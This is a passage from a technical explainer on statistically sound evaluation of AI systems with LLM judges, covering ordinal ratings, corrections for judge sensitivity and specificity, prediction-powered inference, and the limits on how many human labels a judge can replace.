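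Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ordered ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse their direction. Averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that analysed such ratings treated them as numbers.

To check whether the spacing could change the winner, the evaluator compares the share of each system's answers at or above each level. If one system is ahead or tied at every level, it has the higher average however the steps are spaced. In the table, B leads on ratings of 3 or more (100% against 60%), but A leads on ratings of 5 (60% against 10%), so the winner depends on the spacing. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend testing for such a consistent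 lead before comparing averages. They point out that the common rank test for separate groups can mislead in the same way as a *t*-test, since both reduce the distributions to a single comparison.

Many comparisons of AI systems will pass this check, especially when one system is consistently slightly better. The average score is then a reasonable guide to which system is better, though a 0.3-point gap may not reflect the same difference in quality at both ends of the scale.

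### Modelling the grader, the system and the item

An ordinal model uses the order of the ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It assumes that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale, which cutpoints divide into the visible ratings. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so they can be any distance apart. Treating ratings as unordered categories would also avoid assuming equal steps, but *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that this discards their order. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R.

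Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, apply this approach to LLM judges. Their framework, from the UK's AI Security Institute, can estimate the effects of the grader, the system and the item together. In one version, the probability of a rating of *j* or lower follows

log[*P*(rating ≤ *j*) / *P*(rating > *j*)] = *cⱼ* − *φ*

*φ* = average + grader effect + system effect + item effect + grader-item effect

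where *cⱼ* is the cutpoint above rating *j*. A lenient grader, a better system or an easier item raises *φ* and makes high ratings more likely. Suppose 50% of B's ratings are 3 or lower and 90% are 4 or lower. If A's *φ* is higher by 1, those shares fall to 27% and 77% for A. A would then get a 5 on 23% of answers, compared with 10% for B.

Adding an effect for each pairing of grader and system can reveal whether a judge favours its own provider's model. The framework can also separate disagreement about which answers are better from differences in how strictly graders score. In one example, agreement among the graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. The graders had mostly ranked the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale.

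All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the model but don't measure how common these biases are. The basic model assumes that a better system shifts the whole distribution of ratings in one direction, so it can't represent the table above, where A has more of both the best and the worst ratings. An evaluator who fitted it anyway might pick the wrong winner, but plotting the ratings first would reveal the problem.

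Grader effects matter most when different judges assess different systems. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar model that stops a system from ranking higher just because it had a lenient judge. When one judge rates both systems on every prompt, its general strictness affects both systems' scores, so a paired test removes most of that effect.

### Deciding what to test in advance

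A structured record lets the evaluator name the outcomes before either system runs. In the worked example, the plan could name the pass rate as the main outcome and the shares of answers with "unsupported" and "missing" labels as the two secondary outcomes. It could also specify exact McNemar tests, with Holm's correction for the labels. Overall opinions such as "B seems less reliable" don't allow this, because someone has to read them before deciding what to count. Numeric ratings do allow it if each covers a defined criterion. An evaluator can plan to compare average faithfulness ratings as easily as pass rates, so the benefit comes from defining the criteria and labels, not from using categories.

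Without a plan, an evaluator can compare the same two systems on any of four criteria or six labels and handle abstentions in any of three ways, which gives 30 possible comparisons. An evaluator who tries them all and reports the most striking one has not corrected for the other 29.

The plan should also fix the number of prompts. Someone who checks the *p*-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. Some methods allow checking at any time, but Kotawala found that one of them required 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro. Developers can still explore labels outside the plan, and if one shows a large gap, they can test it on new prompts.

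## Correcting for the judge's own errors

A paired test can show that a judge passes one system more often than another, but not that the system's answers are better. The judge may be making different mistakes on the two systems. Suppose A and B are each truly right on 70% of prompts. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The pass rate combines the good answers that the judge passes with the bad ones it wrongly passes:

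A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%

B: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

B appears to be nine points better, and using more prompts makes this false gap look more certain. With 200 separate prompts for each system, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 17.6 points. With 2,000, it runs from 6.3 to 11.7.

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the apparent gap would be the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). As long as that multiplier is positive, the judge's errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 13.

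Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that is right about 95% of each system's answers can still overstate one system's pass rate by five points and understate another's by five, shifting the gap between them by ten points. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, an evaluator can't trust the judge's ranking of two systems less than ten points apart.

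### A judge that reversed a ranking

In a real case from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
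| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower, with a confidence interval of 7.9 to 17.3. The judge marked about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong, and almost none of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5 points, even though both are Gemma models.

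Scoring errors can also differ between prompts given to the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. On 288 responses, its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting. The samples were small, and this spread could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

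A comparison on 300 matched cases is better evidence. A follow-up prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one according to the scorer, and 2.3 points more according to the reference labels. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (interval 1.3 to 12.8). However, the reference labels came from another language model, so the study can't establish which was right.

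### Correcting a pass rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, adapts a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The derivation starts from the two groups of answers that the judge passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

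Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of answers, the true pass rate is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Using the judge's specificity for each system, the formula gives 0.595/0.85 for system A and 0.385/0.55 for system B, which are both 70%.

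The direction of the error depends on how good the system is. This judge overstates true rates below 86% and understates those above it, because a weaker system produces more bad answers that the judge can wrongly pass and fewer good ones that it can wrongly fail.

The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, 30 of 35 corrected figures were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. This is probably because the correction was applied to the judges' own accuracies instead of pass rates. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item, the formula turns an accuracy of 90% into 100%, and a higher accuracy on an easy subset into more than 100%.

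### How the human labels widen the interval

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both human labels and judge verdicts. Errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Its approximate variance is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate on *n* test outputs and *θ* is the corrected rate. Specificity *q*₀ comes from *m*₀ outputs that people labelled bad, and sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ that they labelled good. The next table applies this to the judge that passes 80% of answers.

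| Calibration set | 95% interval, 1,000 test outputs | 95% interval, unlimited test outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good, 20 bad | 63% to 91% | 64% to 90% |
| 100 good, 100 bad | 70% to 84% | 71% to 83% |
| 500 good, 500 bad | 72% to 82% | 74% to 80% |

With 1,000 test outputs, an interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 77.5% to 82.5%. With 200 human labels, the correct interval is nearly three times as wide, and running the judge on more outputs barely narrows it. The correction also divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the judge is close to guessing, this divisor is just above zero, so dividing by it magnifies every error.

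*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable, because the corrected rate is 0% and the interval can't extend below zero. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

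The evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing which outputs to label. Here most outputs are good, so uncertainty about sensitivity matters more than uncertainty about specificity. The paper's rule would assign roughly 124 of 200 labels to good outputs and 76 to bad ones. Its method starts with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad outputs to estimate the error rates.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. The paper's analysis implies that, even with unlimited verdicts from a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

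### What must stay constant

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the test outputs. The share of good outputs can differ between the two sets, so an evaluator may label extra bad outputs for calibration, provided they are typical of the bad test outputs.

A calibration set of unusually hard cases doesn't meet this condition. Crayton's counts give the scorer a sensitivity of 66% on 550 responses chosen largely for difficulty and 97% on the balanced sample. Using the 66% figure to correct results from ordinary responses would badly overstate how many unsupported claims the scorer missed.

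Changing the judge, its prompt or the rubric also makes old calibration data unreliable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The company investigated and found that only the measurement had changed.

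Estimating the judge's error rates on one system's outputs and reusing those rates for another system saves labels, but it can make a false gap larger. Applying the same error rates to both systems divides the observed gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the first example, using A's rates for both systems would increase the false gap from 9 points to 10.6, and using B's would increase it to 16.4.

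On the biology questions, calibrating only on Qwen's answers increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. Calibrating each model separately nearly removed the deficit, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost equal. The judge's sensitivity was lower for Gemma 3 (0.89 against 0.95), but the sum of sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ between the models. Shared calibration still increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit from 4.6 points to 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero.

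*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, before sharing one calibration across systems. This requires labelling some outputs from every system, which reduces the labelling effort saved by using a judge.

### Rare issue labels

When few outputs have an issue, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose 3% of outputs contain an invented dose, and the judge's sensitivity for this label is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 27 of the 30 with the issue and about 48.5 of the 970 without it. It therefore flags about 7.6% of outputs, and 64% of those flags are false.

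The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) is 3%. But it is very sensitive to the estimate of specificity. An estimate of 0.97 would give a corrected rate of 5.2%, and 0.93 would give 0.7%. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, the evaluator would need about 1,800 issue-free outputs with human labels.

The same algebra can set a release threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses it to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate. With this judge, a 3% limit on invented doses becomes a limit of about 7.6% on flags.

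Developers still have to read the flags, because correcting the rate doesn't identify which ones are real. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, MagicSchool's 21 judges flagged an average of 7.7% of the items they checked, almost the same rate as in the example. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags, or 0.6%, were real failures. In production, a second judge did not confirm 94% of 140,000 flagged failures, although this alone doesn't prove the flags were false.

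Rohlfs and colleagues then chose a model for each judge, rewrote most of the rubrics to fail only clear or pervasive problems, and made many judges fail an output only if all of several runs failed it. This left 88 flags, 43 of them real. If errors were independent across three runs, requiring all three to fail an output would cut the false-alarm rate in the dose example from 5% to about 0.01%, but also lower sensitivity from 90% to 73%. Runs of the same judge tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both drops would be smaller in practice.

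The revised judges caught all 570 severe failures in a separate synthetic set. The researchers designed those failures to be unmistakable, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary failures the judges now miss. Some of the improvement also comes from a narrower definition of failure.

### Correcting with the differences between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes a random sample of outputs for people to label, calculates the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, and adds it to the judge's average on the remaining outputs:

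corrected average = judge's average on unlabelled outputs + average of (human − judge) on labelled outputs

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled ones, people pass 154 and the judge passes 160, so the average difference is −3 points and the corrected rate is 77%. PPI++, an adjusted version of this method, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the methods on these numbers, assuming the judge wrongly fails eight of the 154 good outputs and wrongly passes 14 of the 46 bad ones.

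| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 77% | ±5.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 77% | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 77% | ±4.6 points |

With 200 human labels, correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. With the same 200 labels, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 320 human labels without a judge.

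The method works unchanged on numeric scores. If the judge's average rating is 4.1 and people rate the labelled outputs 0.3 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 3.8. To compare two systems, the evaluator can have people label both systems' answers to the same prompts. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's score gap between the systems on those prompts from the human gap, and adds the result to the judge's overall gap. On average, this removes a false gap even when the judge makes different errors on each system.

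### The comparison at ICML 2026

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (ICML 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference never has a higher variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the whole set. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best-adjusted version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance any standard method can achieve under those conditions.

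Another test of the methods used human preferences from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the methods had human labels for about 10% of the comparisons.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

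The uncorrected win rates did much worse. In some comparisons, their intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits. But even the narrowest corrected intervals are too wide to separate models of similar quality. The calibration sets held only 41 to 49 comparisons, and a simple interval from those labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak on this task that using them does not appear to have reduced the number of labels needed.

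Prediction-powered inference also fails when the labelled sample has a different share of good outputs from the test set. Suppose half the labelled outputs and 80% of the test outputs are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 on both. The judge overstates the pass rate by 12.5 points on the labelled sample but by only 2 points on the test set. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 12.5 points from 82% and report 69.5%, while the sensitivity and specificity correction would give the correct 80%. The conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* accordingly calls prediction-powered inference more reliable "often, though not always".

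A random sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14 points, and its interval of 9 to 20 points excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Chen and colleagues also extended the method to cases where the judge's ratings are unevenly spaced on the human scale. Learning the average human score for each judge rating gave narrower intervals than assuming equal steps. All the corrected methods remained valid in these simulations, so uneven steps reduced precision but didn't bias the result.

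### The limit on label savings

No amount of judging can replace more than a fixed share of the human labels. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example with 200 labels, *ρ*² is about 0.46, so the labels could never be worth more than about 370, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

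They then proved that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the system it evaluates. Under that condition, debiasing can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. For example, if 90% of a system's answers are right and 88% of the judge's verdicts are correct, debiasing can make 1,000 human labels worth at most 2,000.

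The rare-label example also meets the condition. The judge is right about 94.9% of outputs, less than the 97% it would get right by marking every output free of the issue. Here *ρ*² is about 0.30, so the judge can save at most 30% of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues measured gains on MMLU and MT-Bench that were usually well below a factor of two. The gains exceeded two only when a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict consistently increased the gain, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. These models are now old, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so a better judge faces the same limit when the systems it evaluates also improve.

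A judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as may be true of checking a duration against a source text. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

The limit also assumes that the evaluator has to learn the judge's errors from new labels for each system. Reusing known error rates could save more labels, but only if the judge makes the same errors on the new system, which it did not do on the biology questions.
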